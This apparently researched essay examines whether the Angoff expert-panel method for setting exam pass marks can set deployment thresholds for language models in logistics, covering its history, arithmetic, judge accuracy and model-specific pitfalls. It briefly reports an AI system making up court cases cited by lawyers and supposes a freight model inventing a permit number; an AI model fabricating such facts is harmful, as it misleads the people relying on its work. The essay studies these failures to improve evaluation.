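# Using expert-panel passing scores (the Angoff method) to decide whether a language model is good enough for specialised work

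## How expert panels set passing scores

The Angoff method is a way to set the score a person needs to pass an examination. Each expert on a panel estimates how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the panel's average estimates for all the questions. The question here is whether the same method can set the minimum performance a company should require before it lets a language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) do specialised work, with logistics as the main case. A second question is how much the experts' judgement suffers when they cannot foresee how the model goes wrong.

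Nobody appears to have published a study in which an Angoff panel set a deployment threshold for a language model. The closest work, *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), proposes measuring how averse a company's stakeholders are to risk, converting that into a statistical confidence level, and using that level to derive the threshold. The case for or against using Angoff panels this way therefore rests on indirect evidence, mostly from human examinations and research on how people judge AI systems.

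### Why the pass mark is not simply 70%

The meaning of a 70% score depends on how hard the test is. If ten hard questions replace ten easy ones on a hundred-question test, a candidate with the same knowledge may score 67 instead of 74.

The other shortcut is to grade candidates against each other. Cizek's 1996 teaching module *Setting Passing Scores* gives the example of a board that puts the pass mark one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the group's average. Under that rule, a weak candidate can pass if the other candidates that year are also weak. This conflicts with the purpose of a licence, which Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe as protecting the public by making sure that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence. They cite 2015 estimates of more than 1,100 licensed professions,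 covering about 30% of workers in the United States.

Standard setting is the general name for documented procedures that tie a test's cut score, the lowest score that passes, to competence. Cizek, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, distinguishes the level of performance a job demands from the point on a score scale that represents it. For example, the job might demand that someone can route an ordinary shipment legally and on time, and the cut score representing that ability might be 68 out of 100.

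Expert panels set a passing score by imagining a minimally competent candidate, an examinee who only just deserves to pass. If such a person would typically score 68 on the exam, then 68 is a sensible cut score, since better candidates will mostly score above it and worse ones below.

Early writers often treated the cut score as a hidden quantity that a good enough panel could estimate, much as a poll estimates public opinion. In 1978 the educational researcher Gene Glass attacked standard setting as arbitrary. Panels kept setting cut scores, but many specialists adopted a more modest position. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, in that the result is defensible because the panel followed rational rules. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there is no "true" cut score that perfect judges with a perfect method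 would find.

Still, judges can be factually wrong about part of what they supply. An Angoff rating combines, in a single number, a value judgment about how good a freight planner has to be and a factual estimate of how often a planner of exactly that standard would get question 14 right.

### A footnote from 1971

The method is named after William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. He described it in a 1971 handbook chapter that is mainly about how to define score scales and make scores from different tests comparable. ETS reissued the chapter as a book, *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). In *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*, Chapman (2014) counts no more than nine sentences on pass marks in the chapter's 93 pages.

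Angoff described two procedures. In the main text, a judge imagines a "minimally acceptable person" and decides whether that person could answer each test question, or item. The pass mark is the number of items the judge decides that person could answer. Testing bodies adopted the second procedure, which Angoff presented in a footnote as a slight variation. In it, the judge states the probability that such a person would answer each item correctly, or equivalently the proportion of a group of such people who would.

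The yes/no and probability versions of the Angoff method can give substantially different pass marks. Suppose a test has ten items, each of which 60% of barely competent candidates would get right. A judge using the yes/no version would answer yes to every item and set a pass mark of 10, while the probability version would give 6. On a real test, the differences from items above and below 50% may cancel out. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes an experiment by Impara and Plake in which both versions led to essentially the same pass mark. However, the panel had used percentages immediately before answering yes or no, which Impara and Plake conceded might have contaminated the comparison.

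Zieky and Perie note that Angoff attributed the idea to Ledyard Tucker, a statistician. According to ETS's *Ledyard R Tucker's Affair With Psychometrics*, Tucker was mainly responsible for setting up the test and item analysis procedures at the College Board and ETS. Tucker left for the University of Illinois in 1960, so the idea was probably at least a decade old when Angoff published it.

Chapman reports that in the early 1980s Michael Zieky asked Angoff whether judges should consider what a candidate "could" do or "would" do, and Angoff replied that he did not think it mattered very much. Chapman thinks it matters a good deal. He believes that talk of probabilities and "borderline" candidates has led panels to guess how weak students usually perform instead of considering what a practitioner must know. Under his stricter reading, which hardly anyone uses, judges would give every must-know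 item a 1 and every other item a 0.

### A modern study, step by step

Boards today usually run a "modified" Angoff study, which adds extra rounds, discussion or data to the probability version. In 1996, Cizek described the Angoff method as the most widely used and most rigorously researched of the item-by-item procedures, despite a dispute over its use in US school tests.

The organisers begin by choosing the judges, who need to know both the subject and the candidates because they will predict what candidates will do. Zieky and Perie, writing about school tests, suggest 10 to 15 judges per panel and expect a meeting to take at least two full days. Cizek advises using as many judges as resources allow.

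Next the panel describes the minimally competent candidate. Babcock explains how the American Board of Radiology does this in *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*. The just-passing radiologist practises safely and handles typical cases well, but may struggle with rare presentations and may not know the newest equipment well. They can tell that something is wrong but may not know precisely why. The judges can write this description because they have met such people.

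Trainers then explain the task, let the judges practise on sample questions, and check that they have understood. Judges often sit the exam themselves, as the radiologists do, partly to understand what candidates face. Zieky and Perie also warn that a judge who sees the answer key may think the questions are easier than they are and set the passing score too high, so they recommend that judges take the test before getting the key.

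For the first ratings, each judge writes down a number for each item. Many people dislike thinking in probabilities, so judges are usually asked to picture 100 minimally competent candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. With four answer options, the number should ordinarily be at least 25, since that many would answer correctly by guessing. For an essay or other open task, the judge estimates the average mark those candidates would earn. The radiology board seems to have stayed closer to Angoff's main text, because its judges decide whether a minimally competent candidate would answer correctly.

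The judges then discuss their ratings. In the version that Zieky and Perie recommend, each judge announces a rating, and the panel moves on if the ratings are within about ten percentage points of each other. Otherwise, one of the high raters and one of the low raters explain their ratings, and any judge may revise. The panel does not have to agree. According to Cizek's summary, a review by Fitzpatrick found that discussion tends to polarise people who already lean one way, and that writing ratings down in private helps to limit this.

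At this point many organisers give the judges performance data, which show how real examinees did on each item and what share of them would pass at the provisional mark. Some specialists object that this brings back grading on a curve, which the method was designed to avoid. Zieky and Perie answer that every standard depends on some idea of what people can do, since nobody would require a three-minute mile to pass physical education. They would rather give all the judges good information than rely on whatever each judge happens to believe. They add that the average examinee is rarely the borderline one, so judges should not copy the figures as their own estimates.

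After seeing the data, the judges give their final ratings. Cizek prints a full set of ratings from 13 judges on ten items. In the first round, the most lenient judge expected the minimally competent candidate to get 57% right and the most severe expected 82%. After the second round, the range had narrowed to between 63% and 79%, while the panel's average had risen only slightly, from 72.6% to 73.8%. Organisers generally welcome this convergence, but Ricker cautions that if discussion and data produce the agreement, the ratings may no longer reflect what each judge expects of candidates.

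The panel recommends a passing score, which the licensing body reviews and may accept, adjust or reject, often after considering which mistake is worse. Zieky and Perie observe that for airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail clearly does more harm than failing someone who deserves to pass, which is a reason to raise the score. They also say the body should document every stage and, after the first round of real results, check whether the outcomes make sense.

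### The arithmetic

Write *p*ᵢⱼ for the probability that judge *j* gives to item *i*, and *J* for the number of judges. The cut score is

*C* = Σᵢ [ (1/*J*) Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ ]

In words: average over the judges, then add over the items. Here is an invented panel of three judges and five items.

| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .80 | .60 | .70 | .50 | 3.5 |
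| B | .80 | .70 | .70 | .60 | .40 | 3.2 |
| C | .95 | .90 | .50 | .80 | .65 | 3.8 |
| Average | .88 | .80 | .60 | .70 | .52 | 3.5 |

The cut score is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. Averaging the three totals gives the same result as adding the five item averages. Candidates can't score half points on these items, so the board would follow Cizek's advice to round up and require 4. This raises the passing score to 80%, though rounding would make little difference on a long test. If the judges predicted well, a minimally competent candidate will score 3.5 on average, and so has about an even chance of passing.

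The standard error estimates how much the passing score would vary with a different set of judges. It is the standard deviation of the judges' totals divided by the square root of the number of judges. Here, the three totals have a standard deviation of 0.30 items, so the standard error is 0.30/√3 ≈ 0.17 items, or about 3.5 percentage points. Ricker's review calls the undivided figure the "standard error", so published values are not always comparable. The formula assumes that the judges are a random sample and rate independently, but real panels are rarely random samples, and their ratings are hardly independent after a round of discussion.

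A further limit, more important for language models, is that the standard error measures only disagreement among the judges. Suppose every judge overrates the candidate in the same way, so that all 15 estimates in the table are .10 too high. The candidate's real expected score is then 3.0 and the panel has set 3.5, yet the standard error is still 0.17. Averaging does not remove a shared bias, and adding judges who share it would only make the wrong score look more precise.

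### Other ways to set a cut score

The Angoff method is one of several in which judges look at test items and imagine the examinee. The Nedelsky method dates from 1954 and works only for multiple-choice tests. Judges strike out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and the method assumes the candidate guesses at random among the rest, so three remaining options give a one-third probability of a correct answer. In the Ebel method, judges sort items by difficulty and relevance into as many as twelve groups, then estimate the percentage of items in each group that the borderline candidate would get right. In the bookmark method, organisers use real test results to order the items from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks the place where the borderline candidate stops being likely to succeed, with "likely" usually meaning a two-thirds chance.

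In other methods, judges assess real examinees. In the borderline-group method, they identify examinees whose skills they consider borderline, and the cut score is that group's median score. In the contrasting-groups method, they sort examinees into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The cut score then goes where half of the people at that score are qualified, or higher if passing an unqualified person is worse than failing a qualified one. If it is twice as bad, the cut score goes where two thirds are qualified.

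Zieky and Perie prefer to judge real performance wherever qualified judges can observe it. They recommend item methods such as Angoff's when that is impossible, or when the standard should reflect the views of people who never see candidates at work. In either case, they want a "reality check" against actual scores. They say that predicting how an imaginary person will answer is much harder than evaluating work one can see, and experiments on judges' accuracy give this some support.

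### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A cut score on a total implies a compensatory rule, in which strength on some items makes up for weakness on others. A conjunctive rule sets a separate minimum for each part of the test. Zieky and Perie give the example of a mathematics test with minimums of 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra has 56 points, the sum of the two minimums, and so passes under the compensatory rule but fails under the conjunctive rule.

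An ordinary Angoff total is fully compensatory, meaning that correct answers on any items can make up for wrong answers on others. Even on Chapman's strict reading, a candidate could miss several must-know items and reach the total with optional ones. This is harmless for many school subjects but makes little sense for others. Zieky and Perie give the example of English tests for language learners, where excellent reading should not excuse an inability to speak. Setting a separate minimum for each part prevents one part from making up for another, but it makes the pass decision less reliable. Each part has fewer questions than the whole test, so luck plays a larger role, and the least reliable part can decide the outcome.

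Guidance from the Council of Europe also lists mixed strategies, and at least one AI benchmark uses a similar approach. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on everyday digital work, a system passes a task only if its overall score is at least 85% and every component of the work scores at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmark's developers varied both numbers across 1,463 runs and found that the minimum of 3 made little difference when the overall bar stayed at 85%, presumably because work averaging 4.25 out of 5 seldom has a very poor part. An Angoff panel might well set the bar at 70%, which leaves much more room for a very poor part.

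## What the procedure assumes about the candidate, and where a language model differs

Before an Angoff panel could set a deployment threshold for a language model, the organisers would have to tell the judges whose answers to estimate. The instruction to picture a minimally competent candidate can mean at least three things when the examinee is a model, and each requires different knowledge from the judges.

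### Three questions for the panel

The organisers could keep the ordinary question and ask judges how a barely competent freight planner would do on each item. The company would then require the model to reach the resulting pass mark. Judges can answer this question without knowing anything about language models, and a company could instead use the pass mark of an existing licensing exam.

They could instead ask how often a barely acceptable model would answer each item correctly. This question is the closest to Angoff's idea, and it is the only one that requires the judges to imagine a model just good enough to use and predict which items it would get wrong.

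Or they could ask how often the model ought to get each item right before the company relies on it. Angoff judges have always done this to some extent. Shepard noted in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) that judges who ignore data on real examinees can assert "what should be rather than what is". A dangerous-goods specialist can answer this question about what the work requires without ever having used a chatbot. They might say, for example, that mistakes about segregation (the rules for keeping apart cargoes that react dangerously with each other) are almost never tolerable.

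So judges who know nothing about models can still give sensible answers to the human-candidate and requirement questions. Their ignorance causes problems later, when the company moves from "the model reached the mark" to "the model is fit for use". Suppose the panel requires 80% on each of 90 routine items and 99% on each of ten segregation items. The cut score is then 81.9 out of 100. A model that answers 81 routine items and one segregation item correctly scores 82 and passes, even though the panel wanted near perfection on segregation. The judges' requirements were sound, but adding them into one score lost the separate requirement for segregation. A judge who knew that a model could fail this way would object to adding them, but one who pictures something like a human candidate has little reason to.

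A pass mark set for people may not suit a language model. If 68 is the right pass mark for human planners, that is partly because planners who score 68 usually have other abilities the exam does not measure. Judges who know only human planners cannot tell whether a model that scores 68 has those abilities too.

### What justifies a passing score

According to Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, a passing score assumes that examinees above it are likely to meet the performance standard and those below it are not, and that the standard is reasonable for the decision at hand. Kane suggests checking these assumptions by asking whether the procedure suited the purpose, whether the results are internally consistent, and how they compare with external criteria. For planners, an external criterion might be how many shipments they later get wrong.

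A panel is fairly well placed to choose a reasonable standard for logistics work. Kane argued in The Bar Examiner (2002) that standards are easiest to defend when failing to meet them poses a specific risk. A lifeguard, for example, has to swim out and bring back a struggling person, and the beach roughly determines how far they must swim. No comparable fact determines how much mathematics a school leaver needs. Much freight work is closer to the lifeguard's case, because a panel can describe what happens when someone loads two incompatible chemicals into one container.

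It is harder to show that a model above the mark is likely to meet the standard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing tests of how well people work with AI assistants, summarises Kane's later theory as a chain of inferences. The examiner goes from a performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real job, and finally to a decision. The middle steps are weak for a model because examiners usually support them with what they know about people.

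Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human tests are instruments calibrated to a human population. They compare giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading although the robot has no pulse. The condition they want researchers to check is called measurement invariance. Write *X* for an examinee's answers, *ξ* for the underlying ability and *g* for the group the examinee belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability *y*,

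*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of answers. In words, if you already know an examinee's ability, learning that it is a model and not a person tells you nothing more about how it will answer. If that is false, a 68 from a planner and a 68 from a model may reflect different abilities.

They mainly criticise the claim that models have human traits such as intelligence or personality, but a company only needs the score to predict how well the model will do the work. It still needs a reason to trust that prediction, and some of the reasons that support a human pass mark do not apply to a model.

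### Whether skills rise and fall together

A hundred-item exam samples a small part of a job. The score can indicate performance on the rest of the job if people who know the tested rules tend to know the untested ones too. This is only roughly true, even of people. Peh and colleagues point out that a person's score on a work-sample test depends heavily on which tasks come up, so examiners need many tasks to get a dependable result.

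Models' skills also largely rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, although some models specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by contrast, scores on a coding benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge were almost unrelated across models (a correlation of 0.04), but some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models, so this one deserves little weight.

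These studies compare whole benchmarks across many models, but a company choosing a threshold has one model and wants to know which items it will fail. Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each of which more than 300 medical students had already tried. They ranked the questions by difficulty for students and for models, and found a correlation of 0.134 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions in the third that students found hardest.

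The low correlation is partly a ceiling effect. More than 90% of the models solved about three quarters of all the questions, which leaves few differences in difficulty to rank. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, there were none that most of the models failed, and on three other exams the share of such questions was at most 1.3%. These exams therefore give little support to the fear that models routinely fail questions any beginner could answer.

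Even so, the company's model may fail a question that most models pass. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out a statistical method for finding such cases. Ordinary test theory predicts a correct answer from the examinee's overall ability and the item's easiness. The method adds a term for how well a particular model and item suit each other, because models can differ systematically in which items favour them. An Angoff judge would need a feel for this fit, which experience with human candidates does not provide.

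### Training and supervised work outside the exam

A licensing exam is rarely the only check on a candidate's competence. Shepard quotes three testing specialists, Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara, whose expert committees often set passing scores that would have failed more than half the candidates. The three doubted these scores because every candidate had completed an accredited programme and closely supervised field work, and most were probably competent. If a panel's passing score failed nine out of ten language models, nobody would have comparable evidence for deciding whether the score was too high or the models were unfit.

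A moderate pass mark is also reasonable for people because there are other safeguards. A new doctor who barely passed the exam still has supervisors, a limited scope of practice and a board that can take the licence away. A company that borrows only the pass mark has none of these. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal by Eric Bressman and co-authors to create similar safeguards for medical AI. An AI system would pass its own board examinations and then serve a supervised "residency" in accredited centres. Its licence would list its approved functions, and a digital licensing board could suspend it. A logistics company could do much of this on a small scale by having planners check every booking the model makes for its first few months. That would make a pass mark borrowed from human exams easier to defend, because the exam would again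 be one check among several.

### Knowing what a borderline candidate looks like

Kane warns in The Bar Examiner that even the human candidate in an Angoff study "is an abstraction". But judges such as the radiology board's can correct for this by remembering colleagues who only just passed.

It is unclear what panellists would remember in the case of a model. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from the same few models. An older, weaker model is not obviously a "barely acceptable" version of a newer one, since it may fail on different things.

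Telling a strong model to behave like a weak one may not produce a borderline candidate. When Li and colleagues told models to play students of low, average and high proficiency, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 94.6% right normally and 93.9% right when playing a weak student. The prompts were short and included no examples of real students' mistakes, so a more elaborate method might do better. For now, judges answering the borderline-model question would be describing a candidate that nobody has seen and that organisers cannot easily produce.

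### One model, many shipments

Different people tend to make different mistakes, which limits the damage from any one misunderstanding. Suppose 100 planners each handle ten battery shipments a month, and each planner has a 5% chance of misreading the same rule and getting all ten wrong. On average 50 of the 1,000 shipments go wrong, and the monthly number is usually between 10 and 90. If one model handles all 1,000 with the same 5% chance of having misread the rule, the average is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

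A pass mark describes the average, so it treats these two cases as equal. The planners are also more likely to discover the problem, because a colleague who has read the rule correctly may notice it. Having a second model check the work may help less than hoped. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which discusses using models as stand-ins for examinees, cites findings that the models' answers converge and vary less than human answers. However, once the company finds a model's mistake, it may be able to correct it for every shipment at once, which is much harder with 100 planners.

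### Runs and versions

The same model can also give different answers to the same task. In a 2016 competition, teams of statisticians each wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets they could not see. For *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the competition's instructions 20 separate times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model that has since been superseded.

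Three of the 20 scripts failed to run. Eight performed about as well as the middling human entries, though none matched the best. Five had extreme errors, and in two of those the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations of the quantity under study. Another script was off by about three standard deviations, which is still enormous for this kind of analysis but easier to miss. The human entries varied less.

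Randomness alone does not invalidate the Angoff method, because its ratings are already probabilities. But a company should run each item several times before comparing the model with the passing mark, because the model may do well on a single run by luck. Peh and colleagues treat the AI's randomness as a separate source of error in a test score, alongside the choice of items and markers. More runs will not fix the other problem in the competition results, which is that right-or-wrong scoring counts a minor slip and a catastrophic error equally.

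A planner who passes will be much the same a month later, but by then a supplier may have replaced the model. The best figure for the effect of an update comes from models used as automated graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that moving from version 4.5 to version 4.6 of the Claude Sonnet model would make an unchanged set of essays look worse by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Recalibrating each version on 100 essays removed the shift on average. Models' own exam results may not move this much, but if a company uses an automated grader, a model could cross the pass mark because the grader had changed. Peh and colleagues recommend repeating their measurements of the AI's unaided performance after any change of model, and it seems right to do the same for a deployment threshold.

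### Equal scores, unequal harm

Uneven skill matters most when some mistakes do more harm than others. In an invented exam with 90 routine items and ten segregation items, a routine error does 1 unit of harm and a segregation error does 20. A human and a model both score 84%. The human misses 16% of each kind of item, while the model does better on the routine items but gets nearly every segregation item wrong.

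| Examinee | Score | Routine errors | Segregation errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% | 14.4 | 1.6 | 14.4 + (1.6 × 20) = 46.4 |
| Model | 84% | 7 | 9 | 7 + (9 × 20) = 187 |

In this illustrative example, the model does about four times as much harm as the human planner at the same score. Researchers have measured uneven performance in dangerous-goods shipping, though not these particular figures. With 16 errors, the total harm can range from 16, if all of them are routine, to 206, if they include all ten segregation items. A human planner could have the same pattern of errors as the model, so the pass mark works for planners only to the extent that such planners are rare.

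Raising the mark would solve this, but it would also reject many models whose mistakes are nearly all trivial. To guarantee that a model does no more harm than the human, whatever its pattern of errors, the company would have to set the mark at 98, allowing at most two errors in 100, because three segregation errors already do 60 units of harm.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the exam matches the work. If segregation questions came up in one shipment in 100 instead of one in ten, the human would cause about 19 units of harm per 100 shipments and the model about 26. The model would then cause about a third more harm than the human, instead of four times as much. A panel that sees only the exam cannot tell which gap the company will get.

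Someone has to choose the 20. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss the same problem in software that looks for skin cancer. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and because melanoma is so rare, a program that never finds any could be right more than 99% of the time. One remedy is to multiply the more serious error by some factor. They add that choosing the factor is a moral judgement, and that some people would deny that a death and an inefficiency belong on one scale. Experienced dangerous-goods staff are better placed than most to make that judgement, and they can make it without predicting anything about the model.

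### Failures that no item can reveal

The panel sets the cut score by adding up its estimates for each item, so a failure mode that no item brings out cannot change the cut score, even if the judges know it well. It doesn't affect the model's score either, so the model can pass by a wide margin and still have the fault.

Exams written for people don't test for many failures because human candidates seldom commit them. Few examiners would think to check whether a lawyer invents court cases, and a multiple-choice question could hardly detect it. Sühr and colleagues warn that publicity about models taking the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and they give the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. In freight, a model might invent a plausible permit number when the real one is missing from the file, and an exam that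 always supplies complete files would not detect this.

A panel worried about unknown failures in a language model might raise all its estimates a little to leave a margin. That would make the exam harder to pass but no better at detecting those failures. Someone has to think of a failure and write an item for it, so ignorance of models weakens the exam before the judges have rated anything.

### A bias that more judges cannot remove

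For the borderline-model question, ignorance also distorts the ratings themselves. Let *T* be the score that a model meeting the panel's own description of "barely acceptable" would really get. Judge *j* sets a cut score of

*X*ⱼ = *T* + *b* + *e*ⱼ

where *b* is a bias that all the judges share and *e*ⱼ is the judge's individual error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The panel of *n* judges takes the average, so its error is *b* plus the average of the individual errors. Square this and take the expected value. The cross term vanishes because the individual errors average zero, and if they are independent their average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The mean squared error is therefore

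*b*² + σ²/*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that the judges share a bias of 8 points towards overrating the model, and that their individual errors around it have a standard deviation of 10 points. With five judges, the mean squared error is 64 + 20 = 84, which gives a root mean squared error of 9.2 points. With 20 judges, it is 64 + 5 = 69, which gives 8.3 points. Adding more judges can't bring the root mean squared error below 8 points. Yet the standard error that the panel would report halves between five judges and 20, from 4.5 points to 2.2.

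The formula assumes that the judges are otherwise independent. Where discussion has made their individual errors alike, extra judges help even less.

If the judges overrate the borderline model, they set the cut score too high. Fewer models then pass, but one with a high total can still make a cluster of segregation errors. If the judges underrate the borderline model, they set the cut score too low and unfit models pass.

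A shared bias is also hard to detect, because it can be present even when the organisers have followed the procedure perfectly and the judges agree closely. A second panel from the same profession would probably repeat the mistake. Shepard makes a related point about human exams, that similar averages from equivalent panels are not evidence of consensus, because individual judges may still disagree widely. Of Kane's three kinds of evidence, only comparison with external criteria can reliably expose a shared bias. In practice, that means checking how models above and below the passing mark perform on real or realistic shipments.

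### The case for using a panel anyway

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that human licences have many of the same defects. Most total scores for people also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, although some licensing exams fail a candidate for certain critical errors whatever the total. Kane writes in The Bar Examiner that one candidate may be skilled in one activity and weak in another while a second is the reverse, and that it is hard to say what overall judgement either deserves. Examiners license both without knowing in detail what mistakes each will make.

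They can also say that somebody has to choose the passing score. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that even "as good as a human" leaves the choice open, since it could mean the average human or the best one. The accuracy needed also depends on the job. A model that replaces a dermatologist's check-up needs to do better than one that supplements a visit to a general practitioner, and presumably a model that books dangerous cargo unsupervised needs to do better than one that drafts bookings for a planner to check. A panel at least has to give reasons for its score, whereas a manager might pick 90% because it sounds high.

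Shepard accepts the argument that "potentially flawed standards are better than none" only if the test is valid for the decision, people will make pass-or-fail decisions with or without it, and the benefits outweigh the harm from wrong decisions. With or without a panel, companies will decide whether to deploy models. Whether a given exam is valid for a model is much less certain, and the judges' expertise in logistics does not establish that it is.

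The comparison with human licences is weakest on limited knowledge of the candidate. A board cannot make a candidate sit the same exam 500 times or follow them through 10,000 trial shipments before granting a licence, but a company can do both with a model. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can change one detail of a question, such as the order of the answers, and directly observe the effect on the same model. A company can therefore remove much of the ignorance that a board has to accept, if it is willing to pay for the testing.

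## Experiments on judges' estimates of examinee performance

Human examinees should be the easiest case for an Angoff panel, because the judges have usually taught or supervised people like them. Researchers have tested how well judges predict these examinees' performance by comparing the judges' estimates with real exam results. Researchers have also tested how judges respond to false data, and whether it matters if judges can answer the questions themselves.

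### How far off the estimates are

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item district-wide science test. The teachers made one set of estimates for the whole group and another for borderline students. They were less accurate about the borderline students, and not very accurate about either group. This is awkward for the Angoff method, because few licensing judges know their candidates as well as teachers know their own classes.

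Ricker reports that Plake and Impara later attributed the teachers' poor result to a lack of training and practice. Other panels have done better. In *Validity of Item Performance Estimates from an Angoff Standard Setting Study*, Irwin, Plake and Impara (2000) examined the panels for a certificate in financial management, with 29 judges in 1996 and 30 in 1997, and concluded that the judges' estimates for minimally competent candidates were valid.

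*Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels* (Goodwin, 1999) found the opposite pattern to the teachers'. Judges overestimated the whole group by an average of 0.12 per item, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Goodwin classed 61% of their estimates for borderline examinees as accurate. According to Ricker, the average difference in Goodwin's study was only 0.03. The judges were less good at telling hard items from easy ones, and their estimates for borderline examinees had a correlation of 0.55 with the real results.

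An average difference can be small because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports the size of the errors regardless of direction. Eight judges rated two 90-question tests that 358 students had taken. Their estimates of a borderline student's chance of answering each question correctly differed by an average of 0.14 from those of a statistical model of the students' answers. The judges were similarly accurate on the first test, with average errors ranging from 0.12 to 0.16.

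An error of 0.14 per item matters more if the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose a panel rates a 50-item test and every estimate is off by exactly 0.14. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the cut score will typically be off by 0.14 × √50, or about 1 mark. If all the errors go the same way, it will be off by 0.14 × 50, or 7 marks. A panel can therefore be mediocre at estimating single items and still set a good cut score. According to Ricker, Impara and Plake similarly suggested in 1997 that judges who predict poorly as individuals may produce a reasonable cut score as a group. Cancellation helps less if a company wants a separate minimum for a few dangerous-goods items, because there are fewer errors to cancel out.

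Judges also appear to share some of their errors. *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014) describes two experiments in which researchers randomly split judges into groups. Before the judges saw any data, the groups' ratings matched each other better than they matched the real difficulty of the items. The judges seemed to share an idea of what makes an item hard that only partly matched examinees' results.

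Organisers also cannot subtract a standard correction, because the direction of the error varies. Peabody reports that the teachers in Impara and Plake's study typically underestimated borderline students, especially on hard items. In a 1995 study by Lorrie Shepard, judges underestimated success on easy items and overestimated it on hard ones. The results may differ partly because researchers defined the borderline group differently.

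### Ranking the items and setting the level

A judge can know which questions are harder without knowing how many people will get them right. Correlations measure only the first skill. If a judge's estimates are all exactly 0.20 too high, their correlation with the real results is still perfect, but the pass mark is 20 percentage points too high.

Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, measured both skills. Seven experts in fitness teaching rated two short multiple-choice tests at home and then revised their ratings in a meeting. They discussed the items on both tests, but for one test they also saw what percentage of all students had answered each item correctly. Novaković counted students as borderline if they scored close to 18, a pass mark based on earlier statistics on the same items.

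| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 27 | 28 |
| Correlation with borderline students' results, before and after the meeting | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before and after the meeting | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |
| Borderline students' average score | 17.9 | 17.6 |

Discussion alone changed very little. After seeing data on student performance, the judges revised about twice as many estimates and ranked the items much better, but the pass mark fell by only one mark and was still above borderline students' scores. The chairperson had told the judges that the data covered all students and that they had no reason to match it, which may be why they used it mainly to compare items.

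The panel was small, with only seven judges. Their ratings for Test 2 were already much better before they saw any data, so the two tests were not directly comparable. The students took the tests only for research, and if they did not try very hard, the judges would look more optimistic than they were.

### What judges do with false data

Performance data usually brings ratings closer to the real results, but this might be because it reminds judges of what they know about candidates or because they just copy it. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) reports two experiments that separated these explanations by falsifying some of the data shown to judges for a medical licensing examination.

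Peabody describes two experiments in which researchers altered some of the performance data given to judges. In one, they randomly moved the figures for borderline examinees up or down by between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations on about half of the items. They worked the false figures into the usual tables, which show how examinees at different score levels did and which wrong answers they chose. In the other experiment, they gave half of the items the results of a different item. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both experiments, whether the data were accurate or not.

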